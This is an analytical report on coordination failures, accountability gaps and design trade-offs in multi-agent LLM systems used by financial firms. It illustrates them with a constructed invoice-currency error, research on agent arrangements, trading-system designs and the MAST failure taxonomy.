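# Coordination Failures and Accountability Gaps in Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Finance

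## What multi-agent systems are and where finance uses them

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Banks and payment firms already use agents to validate payment instructions and draft answers to clients, mostly under human review, and some have begun to connect several agents. Connecting them creates new ways to lose money. An error can arise in what one agent passes to the next, even if each agent works well alone, and agents that belong to different firms can cause damage together even if none of them makes an error. After a loss, it may be unclear which agent caused it and who has to pay for it.

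### Agents, hand-offs and traces

The agents in this report run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a next step, acts through the software tools available to it, observes the result, and starts again. By this definition, a model processing an invoice is an agent if it searches the ledger, finds two suppliers with similar names, opens older invoices to see which supplier fits, and then fills in the payment form, but not if it only turns the invoice into a line of text. The model only produces output, which surrounding software, called the harness, turns into actions such as a database query or a bank transfer. The harness can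 pause for human approval before some actions.

Two agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what the other does or the information it has, even if they never exchange messages. For example, a treasury agent and a payables agent form a system if they read and write the same cash forecast. Two copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context.

A team is a group of agents working on one task, all run by one firm. In some teams, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Other teams work in a fixed sequence without an orchestrator. A hand-off occurs when one agent passes a task, result or instruction to another. The principal is the person or firm an agent acts for, such as the company that pays an invoice or the customer whose assistant logs in to a bank. A trace is the ordered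 record of what each agent received, did and passed on, so a bank statement showing the final payment cannot replace it.

Much of this vocabulary describes software as if it were a human employee. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that would suggest planning if it came from a person. The same applies to "assumes" and "checks" below.

### An invoice for 48,000 kroner

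A constructed example makes the terms concrete. A firm that keeps its books in euros lets a team of four agents pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives from Denmark for 48,000 Danish kroner, about 6,430 euros. A short version of the trace looks like this:

| Agent | Receives | Hands on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | The invoice, for 48,000 kroner | Payee and the number 48,000, with no currency |
| Matching agent | Payee and the number 48,000 | Payee and 48,000 euros |
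| Checking agent | Payee and 48,000 euros | The same record, with a pass |
| Paying agent | The record with its pass | A transfer of 48,000 euros |

The firm has paid about 41,570 euros too much. The paying agent acted properly on a record that had passed its check. The matching agent filled in the missing currency as euros, the most likely value if nearly all the firm's suppliers bill in euros. The reading agent made a simple mistake that human clerks also make. The checking agent's failure is harder to excuse, because it was supposed to confirm the amount and payee, and it could not confirm an amount of 48,000 without knowing the currency.

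The design of the hand-off matters as much as the mistake. The matching agent worked from the extracted record and never saw the invoice. Sending this summary saves the invoice team some reading, but the summary left out the currency. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms on their practice in mid-2026, describe staged customer-facing systems that pass on the whole original context with the task, and see little scope for miscommunication in them.

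### Two kinds of coordination failure

A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome that arises from how agents interact, even if each acts sensibly on the information it has. The invoice example is a team failure because all four agents serve one principal and there is one right answer. They would have reached it with one more fact.

Agents with different owners can also cause harm together through choices that make sense individually. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) open *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* with this example, noting that each withdrawal was understandable but the rush sped up asset sales and helped push the bank toward failure. They then simulated bank runs with LLM agents as the depositors. No agent was instructed to cause trouble, and the bank was viable if depositors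 stayed, but it failed in 77% of the simulations in which agents had no arrangement for committing to stay.

Better information would have saved the invoice payment, but it may not save the bank, because an agent that knew the other depositors were about to withdraw would have even more reason to withdraw first. Preventing a run requires changing what each owner stands to gain or lose by leaving money in the bank, and no single owner can impose that change on the others. A firm can therefore test its own agent thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still take part in a collapse.

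Supervisors have examined this second kind of failure. *The Mills Review*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risks shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looked in November 2026 at what happens to markets when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The article reports that the Bank warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ready cash that firms need to meet their obligations.

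### Three questions after a loss

An accountability gap is a harm for which nobody can identify the responsible agent, step, person or firm, or hold them to account. The question "who is responsible?" contains at least three questions, and answering one may leave the others open.

Causal attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused the harm. Even the small invoice case has no unique answer, because the loss would have been avoided if either the reading agent had kept the currency or the checking agent had gone back to the invoice. Reid and colleagues add that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour appears only when the agents interact. Bank executives already face this difficulty. According to Finadium's *Evident: banks overpromising and underdelivering on agentic AI*, one executive told the research firm Evident that agents become harder to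 monitor as their tasks grow more complex, and that it becomes harder to find where they go wrong.

Principal attribution means determining on whose authority an agent acted. The paying agent clearly acted for the firm, and someone there gave it a mandate to pay approved invoices. But the firm must still work out whether a pass from another agent counted as approval under that mandate. With a customer's agent, the bank may not even know whether the customer sent the agent or authorized this action.

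Those who might have to answer for the harm in the invoice case include the firm, the manager who approved the system and the vendor who supplied the reader. The agent cannot be held accountable, because dismissal and liability, the usual deterrents for people, do not apply to it. Even a perfect trace would not determine who is responsible. Conversely, a firm can settle who pays by writing off the 41,570 euros without finding the faulty step, but it is then likely to make the same payment again.

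### Who governs the agents

How much a firm can do about any of this depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that runs an internal claims pipeline can rewrite, restrict or switch off any agent in it. The invoice team is also under singular governance. This holds even if the firm rents its models from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat firm and vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

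Under federated governance, several organisations let their agents interact under rules that they have agreed on or that a mediating party sets. A card network would be a natural example in finance. Deloitte lists Mastercard, Visa and PayPal among the firms experimenting with agents that transact on behalf of customers. If a shopper's agent and a merchant's agent deal with each other under a network's rules, neither owner controls the other's agent, but both have accepted the same terms and can appeal to them in a dispute.

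Open environments have no common authority, and each side has to verify or distrust the other. American banks faced this situation in October 2026, when JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents cannot move customers' money (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised connectors read balances, and Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. Developers who accept such rules would begin to move from an open setting to a federated one.

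A firm can also misjudge which setting it is in. If an insurer builds a claims assistant for human claimants and a claimant sends an agent to talk to it, the system now contains an agent that the insurer does not govern, regardless of how the system was described when it was approved. The invoice team faces the same change if the Danish supplier starts using an agent to answer billing queries.

### What financial firms use in late 2026

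The most detailed public figures come from Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full version with its questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. In overlapping categories, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The invoice team sends money, so it would be in that small group.

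These figures are firms' own reports from a small sample. The 80% counts firms that have agents, whether or not those agents are connected, so it doesn't measure the use of multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues give better evidence on that. They spoke to insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that organisations have several agents but rarely connect them by design. The main exceptions were coding tools, which run worker agents in parallel, and staged systems, in which a router passes a query to a specialist agent and often only one agent is active at a time.

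Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) tracks the AI uses that 50 large banks announce. In the first quarter of 2026, 31% of the new uses were agentic, up from 15% a quarter earlier. But an announcement may describe a pilot, or limited trial, which is weak evidence about production, where the system does routine work for real customers. In July, PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that about half of banks were at the pilot stage. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about adoption claims, since banks have no clear definition of "agentic" and no agreed way to measure the return.

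JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the *Financial Times*. Agents can still support the research behind those decisions. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech that most current uses involve limited autonomy but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, as The Brussels Times reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

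In lending, AI has made the most progress in preparing files and shortening waits. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania closed commercial loans in seven days in a pilot of its AI tools, down from its usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). The Dutch bank ING may have mortgage agents in early production in the Netherlands and Germany, according to the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026). Teams of agents are harder to find in lending. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes "multiagentic squads" that carry out whole credit reviews, but it presents them as something banks can now build, and McKinsey sells advice on building them.

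Public evidence of use in insurance claims is even more limited. The industry body techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) reports live deployments in insurance, as well as in fraud, capital markets and payments. Reid and colleagues use a hand-off between a claims-triage agent and a claims-assessment agent as an illustration, but do not attribute it to any insurer.

There are firmer examples in the back office. At BNY, the New York custody bank, an agent can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reviews before it is sent. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, but that drop alone does not show how much the agent contributed. JPMorgan's LAW is closer to a true multi-agent system. Deloitte describes it as several specialised agents that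 help the bank's lawyers with custody and fund contracts.

The reports seem to conflict on payments, since techUK describes live systems but the British survey found hardly any firm that expects agents to initiate a payment. Both can be true, because an agent can work on payments without sending money, as BNY's agents do when they validate payment instructions. TechRound reported that purchases completed by an agent for a customer were still at the trial stage, and it quotes a senior executive at the bank Natixis who finds it hard to imagine relying completely on agents for payments.

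Almost all of these figures count deployments. Public data on how often agents fail and what the failures cost are scarce, and some firms may not have such data either. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firmwide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic system reviews. Much of the evidence on how groups of agents go wrong therefore comes from experiments like that of Fu and colleagues, where the researchers built the bank and can count every failure.

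## Deciding between one agent and several, and how to join them

Several agents can do much better than one or much worse, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison. It covers 260 combinations of six sets of test tasks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five ways of joining the agents. On questions for a junior financial analyst, the best kind of team answered 63% correctly and single agents 35%. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

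### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a single agent, which does all the work and keeps the full history in one memory. The other four use three worker agents each:

- Independent agents work on the same task without seeing each other. A final step puts their answers together without comparing them.
- Decentralised agents read each other's answers, debate them over three rounds and settle on a joint one.
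- A centralised team has an orchestrator, which also checks the workers' results before combining them.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator too, but its workers can also send each other messages.

The invoice team, a fixed sequence, fits none of these.

The table shows average scores on the analyst questions (Finance-Agent) and the planning task (PlanCraft). A turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds. The turn counts are averages over all six sets of tasks.

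| Arrangement | Turns per task | Finance-Agent | PlanCraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0.349 | 0.568 |
| Independent | 11.4 | about 0.55 | 0.170 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 0.609 | 0.332 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 0.631 | 0.282 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 0.604 | 0.346 |

### Why teams gained on finance and lost on planning

Finance-Agent consists of 50 questions on topics such as earnings, financial ratios and market trends. Each would typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In one example, a single agent studying a merger searched the news, then the filings, and used its remaining turns to follow one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. A centralised team gave regulation and news to one worker, filings to a second and the effect on operations to a third, and the orchestrator merged their findings. These parts hardly depend on each other, so three agents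 can work on them at once.

PlanCraft tasks come from the video game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, an agent has to look up the recipe, move six blocks onto a grid and craft the wall. A single agent did this in three turns. A centralised team told one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two jobs produced only messages, which used up budget that the agents needed to keep track of the game.

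Most back-office work in finance looks more like WorkBench, another of the six sets, than like either of these. WorkBench covers routine business tasks such as email, calendars and customer records, and gives agents 16 tools. Single agents scored 0.629 and decentralised teams 0.664, while centralised and hybrid teams did slightly worse than single agents. Using a team brought a small gain at best and took more than three times as many turns.

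The invoice task is also mostly sequential, because an agent must read the invoice before it can match the supplier. Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to split the task among four agents. A single agent would still have had the invoice and its currency in memory when it filled in the payment. The firm may want a separate paying agent as a control, so that an agent that reads outside documents cannot send money, but two agents would be enough for that.

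Kim and colleagues write that they matched the budgets by giving the single agent more rounds to make up for the teams' parallel work, but this is hard to reconcile with their appendix. There, a single agent gets at most 10 iterations, while a team of three workers, each with three iterations in each of up to five rounds, can use 45. Some of the teams' gain on Finance-Agent may therefore come from doing more work.

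### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures cannot be multiples of the single-agent failure rate. Single agents failed 53.4% of all tasks, so even 4.4 times that rate would exceed 100%.

The two numbers estimate, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues report a separate ratio for wrong answers, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. It varies a lot by task. On Finance-Agent, centralised teams failed 36.9% of questions and single agents 65.1%, a ratio of 0.57. On PlanCraft, the ratio for independent agents was 1.9. The amplification figures are easy to mistake for error ratios because the paper describes mistakes that "cascade to the final output". Yet once the paper's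 statistical model includes the other measures of coordination, the amplification figure by itself no longer predicts performance. A risk assessment should leave out the 17.2, or at least not present it as a multiple of errors.

The evidence that an orchestrator catches some errors is more direct. Kim and colleagues counted how often an agent failed to use something that it or another agent had already established, as happened with the missing currency. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for centralised teams. Numerical errors, including unit-conversion mistakes, fell less, from at least 20.9% to 18.3%. In hybrid teams, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, and 12.4% of all errors were ones a single agent cannot make, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The additional channel between workers seems to have done more harm than good.

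### What an additional correct answer costs

A centralised team used 27.7 turns where a single agent used 7.2, an overhead of 285%. If cost is proportional to turns, one attempt by the team costs as much as 3.85 attempts by a single agent. The single agent was correct in 34.9% of attempts and the team in 63.1%, so a correct answer costs the equivalent of 2.9 single-agent attempts for the single agent (1 / 0.349) and 6.1 for the team (3.85 / 0.631).

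The average hides the price of the improvement. The team costs 2.85 more per question and gets 0.282 more of them right, so each additional correct answer costs 2.85 / 0.282, or about 10 single-agent attempts. The same sums for the other arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | One attempt | Per correct answer | Per additional correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1 | 2.9 | n/a |
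| Independent | 1.58 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Decentralised | 3.63 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Centralised | 3.85 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| Hybrid | 6.15 | 10.2 | 20.2 |

Independent agents perform surprisingly well. They score about 20 percentage points higher than a single agent at no greater cost per correct answer, although someone still has to compare and reconcile their three answers. The hybrid team is a poor choice because it costs the most and scores below the centralised one.

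These figures are rough because the overhead is averaged over all six sets of tasks rather than measured on finance questions, and because a turn that reads a long filing uses more tokens than one that reads a short message.

They also leave out the cost of human review, which can reverse the result. Suppose a person reviews every answer, and each review costs as much as *r* single-agent attempts. A correct answer then costs (1 + *r*) / 0.349 with one agent and (3.85 + *r*) / 0.631 with the centralised team. These are equal at *r* = 2.5, so if a single-agent attempt costs 20 cents, the team is cheaper when a review costs more than 50 cents, which is less than a minute of most analysts' time. For research that people will check anyway, the team's extra model calls are probably worth paying for.

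### Stronger models and the 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and warn that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent gets about 45% of tasks right. With a stronger model, there might be no reason to use several agents.

The threshold comes from a regression in which the benefit of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone. In standardised units, the effect of more agents is 0.040 − 0.236 × *P*, where *P* is the single agent's score. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, a score of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

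The results also fall into only six clusters, one for each set of tasks. When Kim and colleagues correct for this clustering, the interaction behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient on the single agent's score remains significant after the correction. But that coefficient is not evidence of saturation, since it shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher.

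On finance questions, teams have still helped when a single agent scored just above 45%, the supposed limit. In Kim and colleagues' own data, OpenAI's models scored 0.465 alone and 0.79 in a centralised team, though the figures for the three model families don't average out to the overall 0.631 and deserve some caution. In a newer test, *FinCom* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 public Finance-Agent questions. One agent with tools got 46.0% right, and a committee of agents got 66.0%. Another model graded the answers, and with 50 questions the 20-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

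It is still plausible that teams help less as single agents improve, because a better agent leaves less to gain. On a set of web research tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 alone and 0.48 in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 0.36 to 0.50. The work needed for each additional correct answer also rises quickly. On Finance-Agent, the centralised team removed 43% of the single agent's failures. If one agent already answered 80% correctly and a team again removed 43% of the failures, the score would rise to about 89%, and each additional correct answer would take the equivalent of about 33 single-agent attempts instead of 10. A firm therefore has to measure how well its current model does alone on the firm's own tasks, and measure again when it changes models.

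A formula won't replace that measurement. Kim and colleagues report that their formula picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. But for each of three newer models on the web research tasks, it selected the hybrid team when a centralised or decentralised team did better.

### How trading systems reach a joint decision

When several agents study the same investment, the system needs a way to turn their views into one decision. The most elaborate designs for doing this come from research on trading. Their reported profits are weak evidence of which design is best, but their structure shows what each one protects against and where it is vulnerable.

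*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on a trading firm. Four kinds of analyst agent study a company's accounts, the news, social media and price patterns at the same time, and each writes a report into a shared record. Two researchers read the reports and debate, one arguing for the investment and one against. A facilitator sets the number of rounds, picks the prevailing side and records it. A trader then proposes a trade, three risk agents with different appetites for risk discuss it, and a fund manager approves and executes it. One prediction takes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls.

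The reports have a fixed structure to counter what Xiao and colleagues call the "telephone effect", in which details disappear as a conversation gets longer. The debate ensures that some agent argues against the trade. But both debaters start from the same reports, so a wrong revenue figure can reach both, and an argument about whether to buy may never expose it. A good objection from the losing side may also be lost when the facilitator chooses between them. Debaters can also conform to one another.

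*FinCon* (2024) instead describes a hierarchy, with a manager above a group of analysts. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the manager combines the analysts' reports, makes the trades and revises its investment beliefs after reviewing past profits and losses. These beliefs are written lessons that guide later decisions. A risk component monitors the market daily and updates the beliefs through self-critique. The updates go only to the agents they concern, which reduces the number of messages.

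Using a single manager takes less compute than a debate and makes it clear which agent decided. But Nguyen and Pham (2026) point out in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of 12 such systems, that the decision then depends on how well the manager weighs conflicting reports. Sending belief updates to only some analysts adds another risk, because the others cannot object to a mistaken belief they never receive.

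In HedgeAgents, a system for trading bitcoin, shares and currencies, the agents hold a group conference only when conditions call for one, so they don't debate every routine trade. The trigger for these discussions is hard to set. If it is too sensitive, the agents confer needlessly on quiet days, but if it isn't sensitive enough, they keep trading separately while the market falls, when a discussion would be most useful.

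In ContestTrade, agents compete and are rewarded for being right, even when they disagree with the others, so they have no reason to join a majority. Agents built on the same model can still make the same mistake separately, so Nguyen and Pham overstate the benefit when they write that this design avoids consensus bias "entirely". A contest also needs results to score, and in trading a short winning streak may be luck.

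In FinCom, which is unrelated to FinCon, a supervisor (an orchestrator in this report's terms) can call a research agent, a quantitative agent and a risk agent in turn. Each agent reads the reasoning so far and must either disagree, by naming an error or a gap and supplying better evidence, or commit, by endorsing the reasoning and adding at least one new supporting fact. The rule is only an instruction in the prompt, so a firm can add it to an existing team of agents without retraining anything. It also leaves a record of each agent's objections, which is useful after a loss.

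It is less clear whether the rule improves the answers. On the public Finance-Agent questions, the committee scored 66.0% without the rule and 58.7% with it, a difference of fewer than four questions. On 90 tasks that Yang and colleagues wrote themselves, the rule helped in all three categories, most of all on risk questions, where the score rose from 59.3% to 90.5%. But the same model, working alone and without tools, scored 73.3% on the risk questions, which makes the gain look less impressive. Each category had 30 tasks, and no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 90.5%, though 19 out of 21 does. The scores may therefore leave out tasks that the committee did not finish.

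In the invoice team, the rule would have forced the checking agent to add something of its own. The agent might have opened the invoice to confirm the amount and seen the currency. Or it might have added that the supplier was on the approved list, a new, true and supportive point, and still approved the 48,000 euros. A rule for this team would have to specify which fact the checker must confirm and in which document.

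### Shared memory and delay

Many of these systems let agents write to a common record. TradingAgents uses one, which saves its agents from passing long messages. But an error in the record reaches every agent that reads it. If a treasury agent enters a wrong cash balance in a shared forecast, the payables agent and the investment agent will both act on it, and their agreement will look like confirmation of the balance.

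Nguyen and Pham warn that agents tend to follow the past decisions they retrieve from memory, even after the market has changed. For example, lessons from two years of falling interest rates can mislead an agent once rates rise. They recommend that a system stop using such memories when losses or volatility pass a set level.

Coordination also takes time. Nguyen and Pham estimate that each round of debate adds one to three seconds, and that the price may move against the trader by 5 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent) during a two-round debate. On an order of one million euros, that is 500 to 2,000 euros. The model calls cost far less, roughly $0.50 to $2.00 for one daily decision by a seven-agent system. A fund that holds shares for months can ignore a few seconds, but a firm that trades within the minute probably can't. Supplier payments can wait a few seconds, so delay is a poor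 reason to skip a check on them.

Nguyen and Pham propose a breakeven spread for deciding when coordination is worth it, equal to half the price improvement a team is expected to achieve. They recommend coordination only if the bid-ask spread, the gap between the buying and selling price, is smaller than this. With an expected improvement of 6 basis points, the team would trade only where the spread is below 3. This test is flawed because a single agent making the same trade pays the same spread, so the spread cancels out of the comparison unless coordination leads to more trades. A better test for the same trade would compare the improvement with the cost of the delay and the additional model calls.

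Adding agents makes all of this worse. If every agent talks to every other, three agents have three pairs to coordinate and seven have 21. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their turn counts and project about 157 turns per task for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. Nguyen and Pham find that researchers mostly settle on three to seven agents and two to three rounds. They think three stages are enough for most trading systems: one to propose a trade, one to check the risk and one to execute.

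### Does the method matter more than the model?

A firm with a limited budget may have to choose between a better model and a better way of joining its agents. Nguyen and Pham's "coordination primacy hypothesis" holds that the agents' coordination protocol affects trading decisions more than the choice of model does. If this is right, replacing the protocol should help more than replacing the model.

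Nguyen and Pham rank three kinds of evidence. They consider the strongest to be results from AMA, a live-market benchmark in which weaker models in sophisticated structures tended to beat stronger models in simple pipelines. The second kind is experiments in which developers removed parts of their own systems. Nguyen and Pham report that removing coordination from FinCon and TradingAgents cut the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 15% to 30%, while using a smaller model changed it by only 5% to 8%. The third kind is theoretical work, not directly about finance, suggesting that adding agents helps little without a good structure.

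The ablation experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. They remove coordination completely but only swap the model for a somewhat smaller one, so it is no surprise that removing coordination has the larger effect. Xiao and colleagues compare TradingAgents with buying and holding shares and with four rule-based strategies, a comparison that cannot separate the effect of the debate from that of the model. Nguyen and Pham themselves call the hypothesis untested, because nobody has varied the protocol while holding everything else constant on clean market data.

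Kim and colleagues' results partly support this. On Finance-Agent, moving from one agent to a centralised team raised the score by 28 points, more than the 18 or 19 points that separated OpenAI's models from the other two families when working alone. But the three arrangements in which agents communicate all scored between 0.604 and 0.631, so the choice of protocol made little difference there. Across all six sets of tasks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, while more capable models generally did better.

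A more basic objection is that most comparisons change what the agents see as well as how they work together. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) take this point from earlier work by Ao and colleagues: if a team makes more searches or reads more documents than the single agent, we can't tell whether it won through better coordination or more information. The objection applies to the merger example, where Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to three workers reading more sources than one agent did. The reason for the gain may not matter to a buyer who only wants more correct answers, but it does matter if the buyer could get the same gain by letting one agent search for longer.

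Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to hold information constant. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 yes-or-no prediction markets, such as bets on elections or economic figures, that had closed after the model's training data ended. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompt template, and none could search the web. They scored the forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For example, a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

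| Arrangement | Average score | Cost per market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence of three stages | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |

In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's main test, no two arrangements had a statistically significant difference in score. Looser estimates suggest that discussion until agreement did worse than three of the others, and the two calculate that confirming this would take about 500 markets. Costs differed far more clearly than scores, and the orchestrator cost three times as much as independent forecasts without being more accurate. No arrangement beat the market's own price, which scored 0.152.

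This is weak support for the idea that the protocol matters most, but the test is limited. It included no single agent, so it can only compare ways of joining agents. Turning off web search also removed the parallel reading that teams did so well on Finance-Agent. The arrangements also differed in how much text they processed, from about 15,000 to 55,000 tokens (word fragments) per market, so the sequence's slight lead may come from additional computation.

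A firm can run a more useful comparison on its own work by testing four setups: a single agent with a normal allowance of turns and searches, the same agent with as large an allowance as the team would use, a few independent agents whose answers the firm compares, and the proposed team. If the single agent with the larger allowance does as well as the team, the firm should pay for the extra turns and avoid the hand-offs. For the invoice team, the firm could use a few hundred old invoices with known correct payments, including many in foreign currencies. The single agent might well do best, and the firm would then have to justify each additional agent by the control it adds.

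## Finding where hand-offs go wrong

A firm can find many weak hand-offs before any money moves by going through the team's work one hand-off at a time. It is better to start from traces of test cases than from the design diagram, because agents also pass information through shared files, memory and databases that a diagram may leave out. For each hand-off, the reviewer writes down what the receiving agent needs to know, compares that with what it gets, and asks four questions:

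| Question | Example from the invoice team |
| --- | --- |
| What can get lost? | The reader passes on a number without its currency |
| What might the receiver assume? | The matching agent fills in euros |
| What can happen twice? | The bank's confirmation is late, so the paying agent sends the transfer again |
| What does nobody check? | No agent after the reader opens the invoice |

The reviewer can find lost facts and assumptions by giving a colleague only the message the agent receives and asking them to do the agent's job. If the colleague has to ask what unit the figure 48,000 is in, the agent will have to guess. The firm can prevent double payments by putting a unique reference on each transfer so that the bank rejects duplicates.

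The reviewer should check the instructions agents receive in the same way as the results they return. An orchestrator can leave out a spending limit when it assigns a task, and a request can lead the receiving agent to use permissions that the sender lacks. The reviewer then ranks the weaknesses by how much each could cost the firm and whether it could get the money back.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

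Many recent studies of failures in agent teams start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They collected more than 1,600 traces from seven open-source systems working on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Experts read about 150 traces closely and sorted the failures into 14 modes. To test the definitions, three annotators separately labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

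A model then labelled the full collection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which holds 1,242 of the traces, identifies the model as OpenAI's o1 and reports its agreement with human experts as 0.77. The often-quoted 0.88 is for people labelling 15 traces, so most of the labels behind the percentages below are less reliable than that figure suggests.

The table gives each mode's share of all failures in the latest version of MAST. The examples are constructed.

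| Failure mode | Share | Example in a payments team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design, total | 44.2% | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Pays at once when told to pay on the due date |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The reader approves an invoice |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Matches the same invoice again and again |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% | Forgets a credit note mentioned earlier |
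| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | Keeps looking for a purchase order it has found |
| Misalignment between agents, total | 32.3% | |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | Starts a billing query again from the beginning |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Fills in euros |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Researches the supplier's business instead of matching the invoice |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Sees the currency but doesn't pass it on |
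| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Pays despite the checker's warning |
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | 13.2% | Concludes that an invoice is a duplicate, then approves it |
| Task verification, total | 23.5% | |
| Ending too early | 6.2% | Closes a batch with invoices left in it |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Checks the payee but not the amount |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Compares the amount with the invoice and misses the difference |

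Withholding information is the rarest of the 14 modes, yet it may be how the invoice error began. The shares measure how often each mode occurred in Cemri and colleagues' tasks, not how much it would cost a firm.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the three groups as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier version. The first two add up to the 79% of failures that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the model. In the latest version the sum is 76.5%. Neither number supports their conclusion, because the groups describe what form a failure took, not what caused it. A more capable model might well repeat fewer steps or ask for a missing currency.

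### Why 41% to 87% is not a production failure rate

Cemri and colleagues also report that the systems they studied failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Each percentage comes from one open-source system on one set of test tasks, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 that are now several generations old. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov are therefore wrong to say, at the start of their paper, that multi-agent systems fail "in production" at these rates. The test sets differ in difficulty, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems against each other. They also don't measure how often a payments team fails, and a team that got 41% of invoices wrong would be dropped during its pilot.

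Newer work suggests that the mix of failures also depends heavily on how a firm connects its agents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed trials of systems in which an agent can consult a stronger model. The most common failures were ignored input, which makes up only 1.9% of failures in MAST, and incorrect verification. Ignored input was much rarer on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, than on programming tasks.

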